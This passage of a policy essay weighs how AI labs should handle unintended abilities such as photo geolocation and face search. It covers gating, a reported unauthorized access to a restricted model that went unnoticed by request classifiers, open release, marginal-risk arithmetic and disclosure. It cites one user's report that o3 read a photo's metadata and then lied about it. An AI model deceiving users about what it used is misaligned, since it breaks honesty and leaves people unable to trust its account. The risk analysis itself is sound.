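- It must audit every case since 2017 in which officers used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

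The rule about line-ups corrects an error made in both the Williams and Woodruff cases. A face search picks out lookalikes, so a witness who then sees one of them among five less similar faces will tend to choose that person, guilty or not. The choice seems to confirm the match but adds little independent evidence.

### Warrants, logs and audits

Defenders of gates reply that the law can control what approved users do. The evidence is better for some controls than for others.

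Judges approved the arrest warrants for both Williams and Reid, so the warrant requirement did little to protect them. The sworn statement in Reid's case attributed his identification to a "credible source" and did not mention face search, so the judge had no reason to ask about face search errors. A warrant for the search itself would make officers justify the search before running it. Montana has required such warrants for most police face searches since 2023, but there is little published evidence on whether these laws reduce wrongful arrests or personal misuse.

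People have caught misuse by reading the logs. In 2024 the police department in Evansville, Indiana, reviewed its officers' use of Clearview and noticed that one man ran far more searches than his work could explain. Most of his pictures seemed to come from social media. He had got around the requirement for a case number by entering real ones that had nothing to do with the people he was looking up. The department discovered this by comparing his searches with his cases, and he resigned.

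Often nobody can make that comparison. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office found that 13 of 14 federal agencies did not fully know which outside face search systems their employees used. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that, of the 23 police departments it examined that kept detailed records, 15 had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules.

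These findings suggest that outside auditors with access to individual searches are a better safeguard than rules a department enforces on itself. They do not yet show that such audits prevent wrongful arrests. Detroit's settlement is the most promising test because a court can enforce it, but it covers only one city and has no comparison group.

A lab that hosts its model can keep the log itself, which gives it an advantage over Microsoft and Clearview's customers. An officer cannot delete or withhold that log, and the lab can give an independent reviewer a random sample. The log would also be dangerous because it would list everyone the police had tried to find. Deleting entries sooner reduces that risk but leaves auditors less time to notice a pattern.

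### Leaks through approved users

Every approved user can also pass the capability on. If each of n users leaks access in a given year with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that any one user leaks the capability, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak is 7% with 75 users and 86% with 2,000. The capability can therefore leak even if the gate admits only reliable organisations, because each of them employs so many people.

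*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that a few members of a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, its first day. The group combined the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices and guessed where the model was. Its members reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that they had access before the US government's cybersecurity agency.

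Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of damage to its systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the unauthorized access to reliance on contractors' systems instead of technical controls. The logging was also partly at fault because Anthropic's classifiers looked for dangerous requests, so a group that made none could go unnoticed for two weeks.

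Access to face search has leaked in less technical ways. Austin, Texas, restricted police use of the technology, but the Washington Post found in 2024 that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department. In Moscow in 2020, the activist Anna Kuznetsova paid a seller 16,000 roubles (about $200) and sent him a photo of herself. She got back a list of the places where the city's face recognition cameras had spotted her over the previous month, which a stalker with a photo of her could also have bought.

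Anthropic's newer rules address the first kind of leak by making a stolen or shared account less useful. They require phishing-resistant logins for the two higher tiers, limit the number of users, and bar customers from offering the model to others without separate approval. But an authorised person can still run one search for a friend or for money, and a search for one person can look exactly like ordinary work. An auditor is likely to find it only by asking which case the search belonged to.

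## Releasing a capability openly

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini to paying ChatGPT users on 16 April 2025. Both models could crop, rotate and enlarge a photo while reasoning about it, and users could ask where it was taken. TechSpot reported that, within days, users were uploading menus, selfies and pictures of bars, and getting the models to play GeoGuessr.

### How users found o3's geolocation

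TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had few safeguards against geolocating photos and that OpenAI's safety report did not mention the issue. That report, a system card (OpenAI, 2025), covers identifying people by their faces but includes no test of geolocation. o3 refused every ordinary request to name someone in a photo and 95% of requests designed to trick it, while the older o1 refused 77% of the trick requests. OpenAI's safety framework also set no threshold for geolocation, because it tracked only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

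OpenAI replied that visual reasoning made ChatGPT "more helpful in areas like accessibility, research, or identifying locations in emergency response". In the rest of the reply, quoted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*, OpenAI said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private people in images, and acted against users who broke its privacy rules.

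The journalist Kelsey Piper explained in Vox why this missed the main danger. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) reports that she gave o3 a photo of a beach showing only sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and o3 correctly guessed where her family was on holiday. A stalker who already knows his target doesn't need a name, and a question about a beach includes nothing obviously private that would make the model refuse.

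The viral examples probably made o3 look better than it was, because people share the most striking results. PetaPixel tested ChatGPT on eight of its staff's photos and counted five answers as correct, apparently including one for a photo from Athens that it placed in a park about a mile from the real location. ChatGPT named the exact ice rink in another photo, but a player's shirt and a sign by the rink gave strong clues.

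*Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes a test with a similar weakness. Simon Willison, a software developer, photographed an unremarkable house from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. o3 worked for nearly seven minutes and cropped the photo 25 times. Its first guess was about 200 miles off, but its second was El Granada. Willison then discovered that ChatGPT had given the model his rough location, which may explain the second guess. He also tried photos taken thousands of miles away, in Madagascar and Buenos Aires, and still found the answers convincing.

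Five weeks after the launch, OpenAI was promoting the ability. Katrina Mulligan, its national security lead, demonstrated o3 at a US conference on intelligence from maps and images. The model placed a street scene in a particular district in Bulgaria, and used the type of rabbit and grass in a NASA picture to trace it to Cape Canaveral. Satellite Today's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes her saying that models "not explicitly trained" for such work could outperform highly specialised ones.

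By late 2026 OpenAI had apparently announced no new safeguard aimed at geolocation. The benefits it cited were real, but it had made a selling point of an ability that its safety report did not mention, and had published no assessment of the danger to people in hiding.

### Face search for anyone who pays

PimEyes had already made face search almost as easy to get. A user uploads a picture of a face, and the site finds other photos of that face on the web. Subscribers, who paid about $30 a month in 2022, also get links. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times tried the site on a dozen colleagues, with their consent. It found photos of all of them, including some they had never seen. PimEyes tells users to search only for their own faces, but it has no reliable way to check that they do.

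Other people can also build on an open product. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, a language model and online directories of people. Their system, I-XRAY, let the wearer look at a stranger and often get the person's name, and sometimes their home address, on a phone. The students meant it as a warning, so they kept the code private and published advice on opting out of the databases.

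Meta answered that the students' software would work with photos from any camera. This was true, but glasses make it much easier to photograph a stranger unnoticed. Meta's glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that people have been physically disabling it.

In June 2026 WIRED found code for an unreleased face recognition feature, NameTag, in the phone app for the glasses. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* explains that NameTag would turn each face the glasses saw into a template and compare it with templates stored on the wearer's phone. Meta could send updates to the stored templates.

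*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been in the app since January. Meta removed it a day after WIRED's report and denied that the two were related. In September, two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, filed a proposed class action over NameTag and Meta's use of photos to train AI models. Meta called the suit meritless.

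In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey described the glasses as "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that they asked Meta for answers by 25 November. Their inquiry concerns images that the glasses capture without consent and that Meta allegedly uses to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

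The danger of NameTag would depend mostly on whose templates Meta put on the phone. If Meta stored only templates of friends who had agreed, the feature would resemble Facebook's old photo tagging and could help blind wearers. If Meta added templates from public Instagram profiles, any wearer could identify many strangers.

### The case for openness

People who favour open release mainly argue that it benefits the public widely, that it teaches people what the technology can do, that it gives citizens the same tools as the police, and that restricting one product achieves little when others do the same job.

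The benefits are easy to show for geolocation. In April 2021 Rene Compean got lost while hiking in the mountains near Los Angeles and sent a friend one grainy photo of his legs above some rocks. The sheriff's department published the photo. Ben Kuo, whose hobby was working out where photos were taken, compared it with satellite images and identified Compean's location, and rescuers found him soon afterwards.

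Similar work can expose war crimes. In 2018 a video showed soldiers killing two women and two children, and Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake. BBC Africa Eye, working with Amnesty International and independent analysts, matched the mountain ridge in the background to a place in the country's far north. A military court later sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison.

Giving access only to rescue teams and newsrooms would preserve much of this benefit. But Kuo belonged to neither, and Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, started out as an unemployed blogger studying videos of the war in Syria. A lab checking applicants might well have turned both away. This objection is somewhat weaker for rescues now, because a sheriff's department with a good model depends less on a hobbyist seeing the photo. It still applies to freelancers and beginners, especially in countries where a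 lab can't easily check who they are.

Willison argues that open release raises awareness. Anyone with reason to fear for their safety needs to know that even a bland photo could reveal where they are, and he thinks people understand this better when they see it first-hand. The o3 episode supports his argument, since users publicised an ability that OpenAI's safety report had left out.

Informing the public doesn't require giving everyone the tool, though. The I-XRAY students warned people by publishing a video without releasing their code. Publicity also comes too late for photos already online, and it alerts stalkers to the tool. Supporters of openness can reply that companies choose flattering demonstrations, so outsiders need access to check them. That is a good reason to give independent testers access, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone.

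The argument for equal access to face search is that police already have it. In 2020, after police in Portland, Oregon, let officers cover their names at protests, the activist Christopher Howell began building a face recognition tool to identify them. Sometimes a citizen's tool works better than the police's. German police had been looking for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the militant Red Army Faction, for about three decades. The journalist Michael Colborne used PimEyes to find photos of a woman who looked like her in a Berlin capoeira group, reportedly in about half an hour. Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024, but said that a separate tip had led them to her.

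Even with the same tool, police have more power than citizens. An officer can arrest a protester he identifies, but a protester who identifies an officer can usually only complain or publish his name. Open access also lets private people search for one another, and a woman hiding from her former husband gains nothing when he has the same tool as the police.

Restricting police use of face search would also make access more equal. Supporters of openness can fairly object that police departments have often broken their own rules on face search. But journalists and defence lawyers with approved access could expose such abuses, so this is a stronger argument for giving them access than for releasing the tool to everyone.

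The argument about substitutes applies well to o3, because restricting that model alone would have prevented little. According to TechSpot, TechCrunch found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that could not reason with images, gave the same answer as o3 more often than not, and did so faster. o3 did better on a photo of a purple rhino head mounted in a bar, which it correctly placed in a Brooklyn speakeasy, while GPT-4o suggested a British pub. Willison also got impressive results from two of Anthropic's models.

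But OpenAI also controlled GPT-4o and could have restricted both. If each lab can excuse itself by pointing to the others, none has a reason to act. A common rule could solve this for products that companies host, but not for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Open products and open weights

A company can quickly change a product it has released openly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it stopped letting users choose older models such as o4-mini-high, the best geolocator in Bellingcat's first test. After complaints it brought back GPT-4o for paying users, but the models that had located photos best remained unavailable, GIJN reports. OpenAI now lists o3 as "no longer in production". OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn these models because of geolocation, but it could have withdrawn them just as quickly for that reason. Withdrawal also deprives investigators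 of a tool they may rely on.

PimEyes, too, changed its product in 2023, when it began blocking searches for children's faces after years of allowing them. The block made new searches of this kind harder but didn't undo earlier ones.

Nobody can do the same with weights that people have downloaded. GeoCLIP, a specialised geolocator built from OpenAI's CLIP, has been free to download since 2023. Its developers trained it on 4.72 million geotagged photos (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *GEO-Detective*). It works much like CLIP, but matches photos to a large set of stored locations instead of captions. Its developers reported that it placed about 14% of photos in a standard Flickr test within 1 km of where they were taken. OpenAI could not have prevented GeoCLIP by later suppressing geolocation in ChatGPT, because GeoCLIP's developers already had CLIP's weights.

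### How long one lab's restraint can matter

Google's decision to withhold face search may have helped delay it by about six years, because few others could build it. A lab that suppresses geolocation today delays it much less. In Anthropic's September 2026 test, the open-weight Kimi K3 placed almost as many photos within 1 km as Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic had completely suppressed geolocation in Opus 5, a stalker who switched to Kimi K3 would have found the right street for about one fewer photo per hundred. For Mythos 5, the difference would have been about six photos per hundred.

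The difference between open-weight and closed models is also fairly small for text. Anthropic tested how well models could locate people from their posts. Of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 came close to the best models tested, and GLM 5.2 was about 5 km further off than Kimi K3. Anthropic concluded from the narrow spread that the core abilities were "now common across models".

These comparisons assume that a stalker will switch to another model if one refuses. Many people who look for someone on a whim use the chatbot they already have, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. Large open-weight models are too big for most home computers, although hosting companies often offer cheap access to them. A popular chatbot's refusal can therefore protect people from casual searchers for longer than from determined ones.

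Suppression hinders determined searchers only until someone releases an open-weight model that works about as well. Deciding whether to publish weights is therefore a heavier responsibility than deciding whether to leave a hosted feature on, because a release permanently limits what every other lab can achieve through restraint. An early release by a leading lab undermines that restraint more than a release that only matches models people can already download.

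### What people can do for themselves

People who post photos can try to make them harder to locate. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on o3:

| Change to the photo | Right country | Right city | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27% | 33% |
| Visible notice forbidding geolocation | 6% | 4% | 94% |
| False place labels | 39% | 27% | 15% |
| Small symbols meant to disrupt the model | 49% | 29% | 14% |
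| Altered metadata | 52% | 27% | 30% |

The visible notice was the only change that worked well. The false labels misled o3 about some countries, but o3 named the right city just as often. Both the labels and the symbols made o3 more willing to guess. The results are given in whole percentages, so the researchers probably used only about 100 photos, and differences of two or three points mean little.

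The researchers then tried the same changes on GEO-Detective, a system they built by giving o3 extra tools such as reverse image search. GEO-Detective declined to answer 84% of the time when the photo carried the notice, compared with 94% for o3 alone.

Even this protection is fragile. The notice doesn't hide any clues, so it works only while it stays on the photo and the model obeys it. Labs have good reason to train models to ignore instructions inside images, because attackers hide commands there. As that training improves, a notice may stop working without anyone intending it. Apparently nobody has published a similar test on the leading models of late 2026.

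Altering the metadata did not affect o3's guesses, but removing location data from a photo is still worthwhile, because anyone who gets the original file can read the coordinates without AI. Willison passes on one user's report that o3 read a photo's metadata and then lied about it.

Invisible changes to photos are a poor long-term defence, as face search has shown. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a tool that slightly alters the pixels of a person's photos so that a system trained on them learns the wrong features. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that newer face recognition models could overcome such changes. Someone who posts a protected photo can't update the copies that others have saved, so a searcher can keep one and wait for a better model. The same problem applies to photo geolocation.

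Keeping clues out of a photo is safer than trying to confuse the model. A person can crop out the view from a window, close the curtains or choose a plain wall. PetaPixel advises against posting pictures of one's current location. Waiting until after a trip prevents anyone from using the photo to find the person there, but it doesn't help with photos of their home or other places they regularly visit.

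Leaving the ability open also lets anyone check whether a chatbot can tell where a photo was taken before posting it. A correct answer is a useful warning, but people should take little reassurance from a wrong one, because another model may already do better and later ones probably will.

All of these measures depend on controlling the photo. PimEyes lets people ask it to hide results that show their face, but they have to give it a picture of themselves first. The request doesn't remove the photos from the web or from other face search engines. If someone's employer or relatives post pictures of her, she can only ask them to stop, and only if she knows about the pictures.

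## How to judge which response is right

A lab cannot decide whether to suppress, gate or release a capability until it knows the capability exists, so a good decision starts with a search for capabilities it did not aim for.

### Finding an ability nobody was looking for

Labs can search with broad test suites, outside testers, automated tools and monitoring of how people use a model.

A test suite is easy to repeat on each new model, but it covers only the skills someone thought to include, and it can underestimate those. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that labs may test a model with fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than its later users will have. Refusals can also hide an ability. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini came first in Bellingcat's first test, but o4-mini gave Grainge and colleagues no usable answer 61% of the time, largely because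 it refused. A lab should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers and test a copy of the model that has had no refusal training.

Outside testers try things that a lab's own staff would not, but they often get access only after release. Labs also promise little about looking for unknown kinds of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, and every company got between 0% and 10% for commitments to do this. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, but no company described a process designed to find them. The scores cover only written commitments, so some labs may search more than they promise.

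The idea behind automated search is to have one model test another. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the tester the "scientist" and the other model the "subject". Their system repeats four steps:

1. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
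2. It compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it adds little.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The system records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so there were still new tasks to find. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist instead, it found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, including many unlike those GPT-4o had set itself. A lab should therefore use several models as scientists.

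The method would not have found photo geolocation, because the researchers used only text tasks with a single reply. The automatic scores were also least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a surprising ability is most likely to matter. But a lab could give the scientist a set of photos and ask it to look for ways to harm the people in them.

Monitoring can catch abilities that all of these tests missed. Anthropic added classifiers against weapons development after it found people misusing Claude for that purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists user feedback and press reports among the ways the company learns of safety incidents. It also treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But somebody may already have been hurt by the time the lab notices a problem. Monitoring is also of little use for open-weight models, since their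 developers normally can't see what people do with them.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many unknown abilities are caught by outside testers or monitoring, so we can't rank the four methods on evidence. A lab that hosts its model can use all four, but one that plans to publish the weights has to rely on what it can find beforehand.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Once a lab has found an ability, it needs to know how much harm a release would add to what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step procedure for estimating this marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, but it works for hosted ones too. Applied to a hosted model that can locate photos, it looks like this:

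| Step | Photo geolocation |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A former partner has a recent photo of someone in hiding |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | He could search by hand, ask hobbyists or use another model |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Stalking laws mostly apply afterwards; she can crop her own photos but not other people's |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Compare how often people like him succeed with and without the model |
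| 5. Ask how easily new defences could help | The lab can limit precision, but nobody can repair photos already online |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody knows how many searchers would switch models after a refusal |

Most evidence falls short at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their procedure and found that six were incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though this didn't make them wrong. Anthropic's geolocation tests have the same gap. They measure what models can do, and the company acknowledges that it did not directly measure how much the models help people. A lab could measure this by giving ordinary volunteers a set of photos, letting half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and comparing how many in each group find the right street.

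Kapoor and colleagues also analysed two cases, judging that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people. Both judgements rested on what models could do in early 2024. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to one model because of its hacking skill, so a lab has to repeat the analysis as models improve.

The procedure leaves out the benefits of a release, so it can't settle a decision by itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the procedure covers only risks somebody has already thought of. It also can't make separate companies act together.

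### How small additions become a large one

The most serious criticism of marginal risk concerns what a lab compares its model with. Let R₀ be the risk before any of these models existed, and Rₙ the risk after n releases. If each lab compares its model only with the previous release, the additions sum to the whole increase:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

The increase in capability from each release can be small enough to approve even if the total increase is not. In Anthropic's photo test, for example, the weakest of the five models placed 9.9% of photos within 1 km, and the strongest placed 23.7%. If labs had released these models in order of accuracy, no release would have added more than 7 percentage points, but together they would have added almost 14.

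*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models in their safety policies. This could let a lab weaken its safeguards because a rival's were weaker. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

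The comparison can mislead even if every lab makes it honestly. Suppose, in an example adapted from the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, that three developers each have a model with an independent 80% chance of locating a particular victim. A stalker who tries all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one lab suppresses the ability, he still succeeds 96% of the time. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that its model adds only about 3 percentage points, even though the three models together create almost all of the danger.

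Williams and colleagues also point out that some risks grow with the number of users. If a popular lab drops its safeguards to match an obscure rival, many more casual searchers can easily find someone, even though the most capable tool available has not improved.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. OpenAI already compares the help its models give with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons of this kind uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A 2023 baseline for geolocation would include only GPT-4V, which is much weaker than today's chatbots, so nearly all of their street-level accuracy would count as added risk.

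A lab needs to compare its model with current rivals to estimate what its restraint alone would achieve. It also needs to compare the model with a fixed baseline to track how much danger the whole industry has added, which regulators need to know.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose users ask a hosted model 1,000,000 times where a photo was taken. Of these requests, 2,000 are malicious, and 400 of those succeed only because of this model. The other 1,600 malicious requests fail or would have succeeded with another tool.

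The lab considers two safeguards. One is a blanket refusal to locate photos, which stops 320 of the 400 harmful successes and blocks 598,800 benign requests. It misses the other 80 harmful successes because the model does not recognise every question about location. The other limits answers to nothing more precise than the city. It stops 300 harmful successes and blocks 49,900 benign requests from people who needed a more precise location.

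| | Harms averted | Benign requests blocked | Blocked per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-level limit | 300 | 49,900 | about 166 |
| Blanket refusal | 320 | 598,800 | about 1,871 |
| Moving from the limit to refusal | 20 more | 548,900 more | about 27,445 |

The average for blanket refusal, 1,871 benign requests refused per harm averted, is misleadingly low because the lab could avert most of the harm with the city limit. The lab should instead judge refusal by the last row, where averting each additional harm means refusing 27,445 benign requests.

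The city limit is worth having if an average harm is more than 166 times as bad as the loss from an average blocked request. If it is more than 27,445 times as bad, blanket refusal is better than the city limit.

The right response can therefore depend on how severe the harm is. If a user loses ten minutes to each blocked request, the limit takes up about 28 hours for each harm it prevents, which is easy to justify for anything as serious as stalking. Moving from the limit to blanket refusal takes up about 4,600 hours, or more than six months, for each additional harm prevented. That would be too much to prevent an unwanted message but not to prevent a murder. If a user loses only one minute to each blocked request, the time lost to prevent each additional harm falls to about 19 days, and the case for refusal becomes much stronger.

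Some requests may also be worth far more than the average. The 49,900 people who need more than the city might include a rescue team looking for a lost hiker. A gate could give precise answers to approved users such as this team. Suppose approved users make 10,000 of these requests, and answering them precisely leads to 5 more harms. The gate then restores 2,000 useful answers for each extra harm. This is worthwhile only if H/B is below 2,000, which is more likely for a rescue team than for a curious holidaymaker because B would be much larger.

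Substitutes also change which response is right. Suppose a free model catches up, and three-quarters of the 400 successful searchers would use it if the lab's model refused. Only 100 harms would then still depend on the lab's model. The city limit would avert 75 of them, blocking about 665 requests for each. Blanket refusal would avert 80, but the last 5 would each require blocking about 109,780 more requests.

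However, benign users can also switch. If three-quarters of the benign users the lab blocks get their answer from the free model, the benefit lost for each harm averted returns to its original level. Substitutes therefore weaken the case for a safeguard only if malicious users are more willing to switch than benign users. This is probably true of determined stalkers but probably not of malicious users acting on a whim.

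The true numbers would be hard to find. If two in every thousand requests were malicious, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 requests to see 100 malicious ones, and they would miss any that looked innocent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under such uncertainty and when harms are hard to quantify. It describes an alternative used in climate planning called robust decision making, in which planners look for an option that does well across many possible futures. In this example, the city limit beats both leaving the ability open and blanket refusal for any H/B between 665 and 27,445, with or without the free model and even if benign users don't switch, so a lab could choose it without knowing exactly how bad the average harm is.

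Some industries set a ceiling on harm instead of weighing it against benefits. US aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once per billion flight hours. In the example, the city limit leaves 100 harms per million requests and refusal leaves 80, so a ceiling of 90 would require refusal no matter how many benign requests it blocked. A ceiling protects victims better, but someone still has to decide how high to set it.

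The same method would probably favour refusing to name private people from their faces, because refusing would block far fewer useful answers for each harm prevented.

### Which risks the labs' frameworks track

Labs have written down in advance how they will respond to some dangerous capabilities, but none of the three leading labs' frameworks sets a threshold for privacy or surveillance.

| Lab | Capabilities and risks tracked |
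|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | The same kinds of weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that could undermine human control |

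The Google DeepMind entry comes from Stelling and colleagues, who found that Google DeepMind covered standard risk areas most broadly of the 12 companies. But they gave its framework 20% overall, compared with 34% for Anthropic's and 33% for OpenAI's, and marked it down for vague wording.

The omission follows from how labs choose what to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Stalking someone through a photo is plausible, and a lab can measure the ability behind it, but stalking is not new. The benchmark for severe harm in OpenAI's 2026 framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so murders by separate stalkers would not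 meet it even if they totaled more than 50.

A reasonable argument for this focus is that a framework covering every harm might distract a lab from the ones that could kill millions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and research on social effects. But a usage policy sets rules for customers and doesn't commit the lab to test for an ability or to change its response when the ability reaches a certain level. Anthropic did test geolocation in 2026, but its framework doesn't require it to do so again.

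*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance alone does not reveal those risks. That is true of surveillance in general, where the harm depends on who is watching whom. It is a weaker reason to leave geolocation out of the thresholds, because a geolocation score can show when a lab needs to reassess the risk, even though it can't measure the harm.

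A written threshold also protects people only if it stays in place. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, describes a developer that first said it would not release a high-risk model outside the company, and later allowed release with enough safeguards. The change may have been sensible, but people relying on the original promise would need to know about it.

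### Who should decide

The lab has the test results and the usage records, and it can change a hosted model within hours. It also earns money from users and nothing from the people those users search for, so it has a reason to set H too low. Outside checks are weak. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic says it has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, but those reports concern catastrophic risks.

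Kapoor and colleagues make a good case for giving users more say. With a closed model, one company decides for everyone what the model may do, whereas an open-weight model lets each developer set different limits. This works well when users bear the consequences of their own choices, but badly for locating strangers, because the stranger, rather than the user, risks an unwanted visit.

The people in the photos face the greatest risk, but they are the hardest to consult. Grainge and colleagues note that people are typically unaware of these inferences and have no control over them. A lab can't contact a stranger before each request, and a register of addresses that a model must never reveal would itself be a list of people in hiding. However, groups can speak on their behalf. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* discusses proposals to set risk limits with public input, for example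 through panels of different interest groups. For geolocation, such a panel should include domestic violence organisations and exiled dissidents as well as journalists and rescue teams.

Regulators can bind every lab at once, which no lab can do. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to implement its safety recommendations. But regulators took years to act on face search, and some governments want these tools for themselves. A government that buys face searches is poorly placed to decide alone how easily people should be able to avoid being identified.

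It is probably best to separate the facts from the values. The lab should measure how well the model works, how many requests a safeguard blocks and how many harms it averts, and outsiders should be able to check the results. An independent regulator, advised by a panel that includes likely victims, should decide how many blocked requests are acceptable to avert one harm. Until such a regulator exists, the lab has to set a provisional figure, because leaving the ability open is also a choice. Users should decide only what concerns them alone, such as whether the model may locate photos in their own albums.

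### Findings that should change the response

A response that was right at launch can become wrong within months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, arguing that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow. A lab should therefore decide in advance which findings would make it change course:

| Finding | Change |
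|---|---|
| The model places more than a set share of new photos within 1 km | Limit precision for the general public |
| A new tool or prompting method clearly improves its accuracy | Retest before leaving access as it is |
| Monitoring or a victim's report reveals someone using it to find a person | Tighten access at once, then investigate |
| Users find a reliable way round a refusal or limit | Repair it, or withdraw precise answers until the lab can |
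| The safeguard blocks many requests from rescuers, reporters or blind users | Open a gate for them |
| A better classifier separates harmful from benign requests | Replace blanket rules with narrower ones |
| A free model matches this one, and searchers have measurably moved to it | Reconsider refusals that now avert little harm, and tell regulators that total risk has risen |

The threshold share in the first row could be one photo in ten. Three of the four Claude models in Anthropic's September test were well above that. The number is a judgement, but a rough threshold fixed in advance is better than none, because a lab that waits for the results can always find a reason to set it just above them.

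The trigger for testing also has to suit the ability. One framework quoted in *Silent Revision* sets a goal of evaluating systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Quarterly tests would suit geolocation, but a model that already places a fifth of photos within 1 km can't improve sixfold on that measure.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends only light checks for open-weight models well below the best closed ones. A lab should apply that rule to each ability separately. Kimi K3 was far behind Claude Opus 5 at guiding simulated drones, but almost level with it at finding the right street.

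One credible report of harm should be enough to tighten access to a hosted model, because the lab can reverse the change if the report is wrong. Loosening a safeguard needs stronger evidence, because restoring it would not undo harm such as a stalker learning someone's address. Publishing the weights needs the strongest evidence, because the lab could no longer act on any of the findings in the table.

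## What to disclose, to whom and when

A lab that has found a dangerous ability and decided what to do about it still has to decide what to tell other people. It can disclose four separate things:

- existence: that the model has the ability
- strength: how often it succeeds, on what material and with which tools
- response: what the lab has suppressed, gated or left open, and how well that works
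- misuse: how people have used the ability to cause harm

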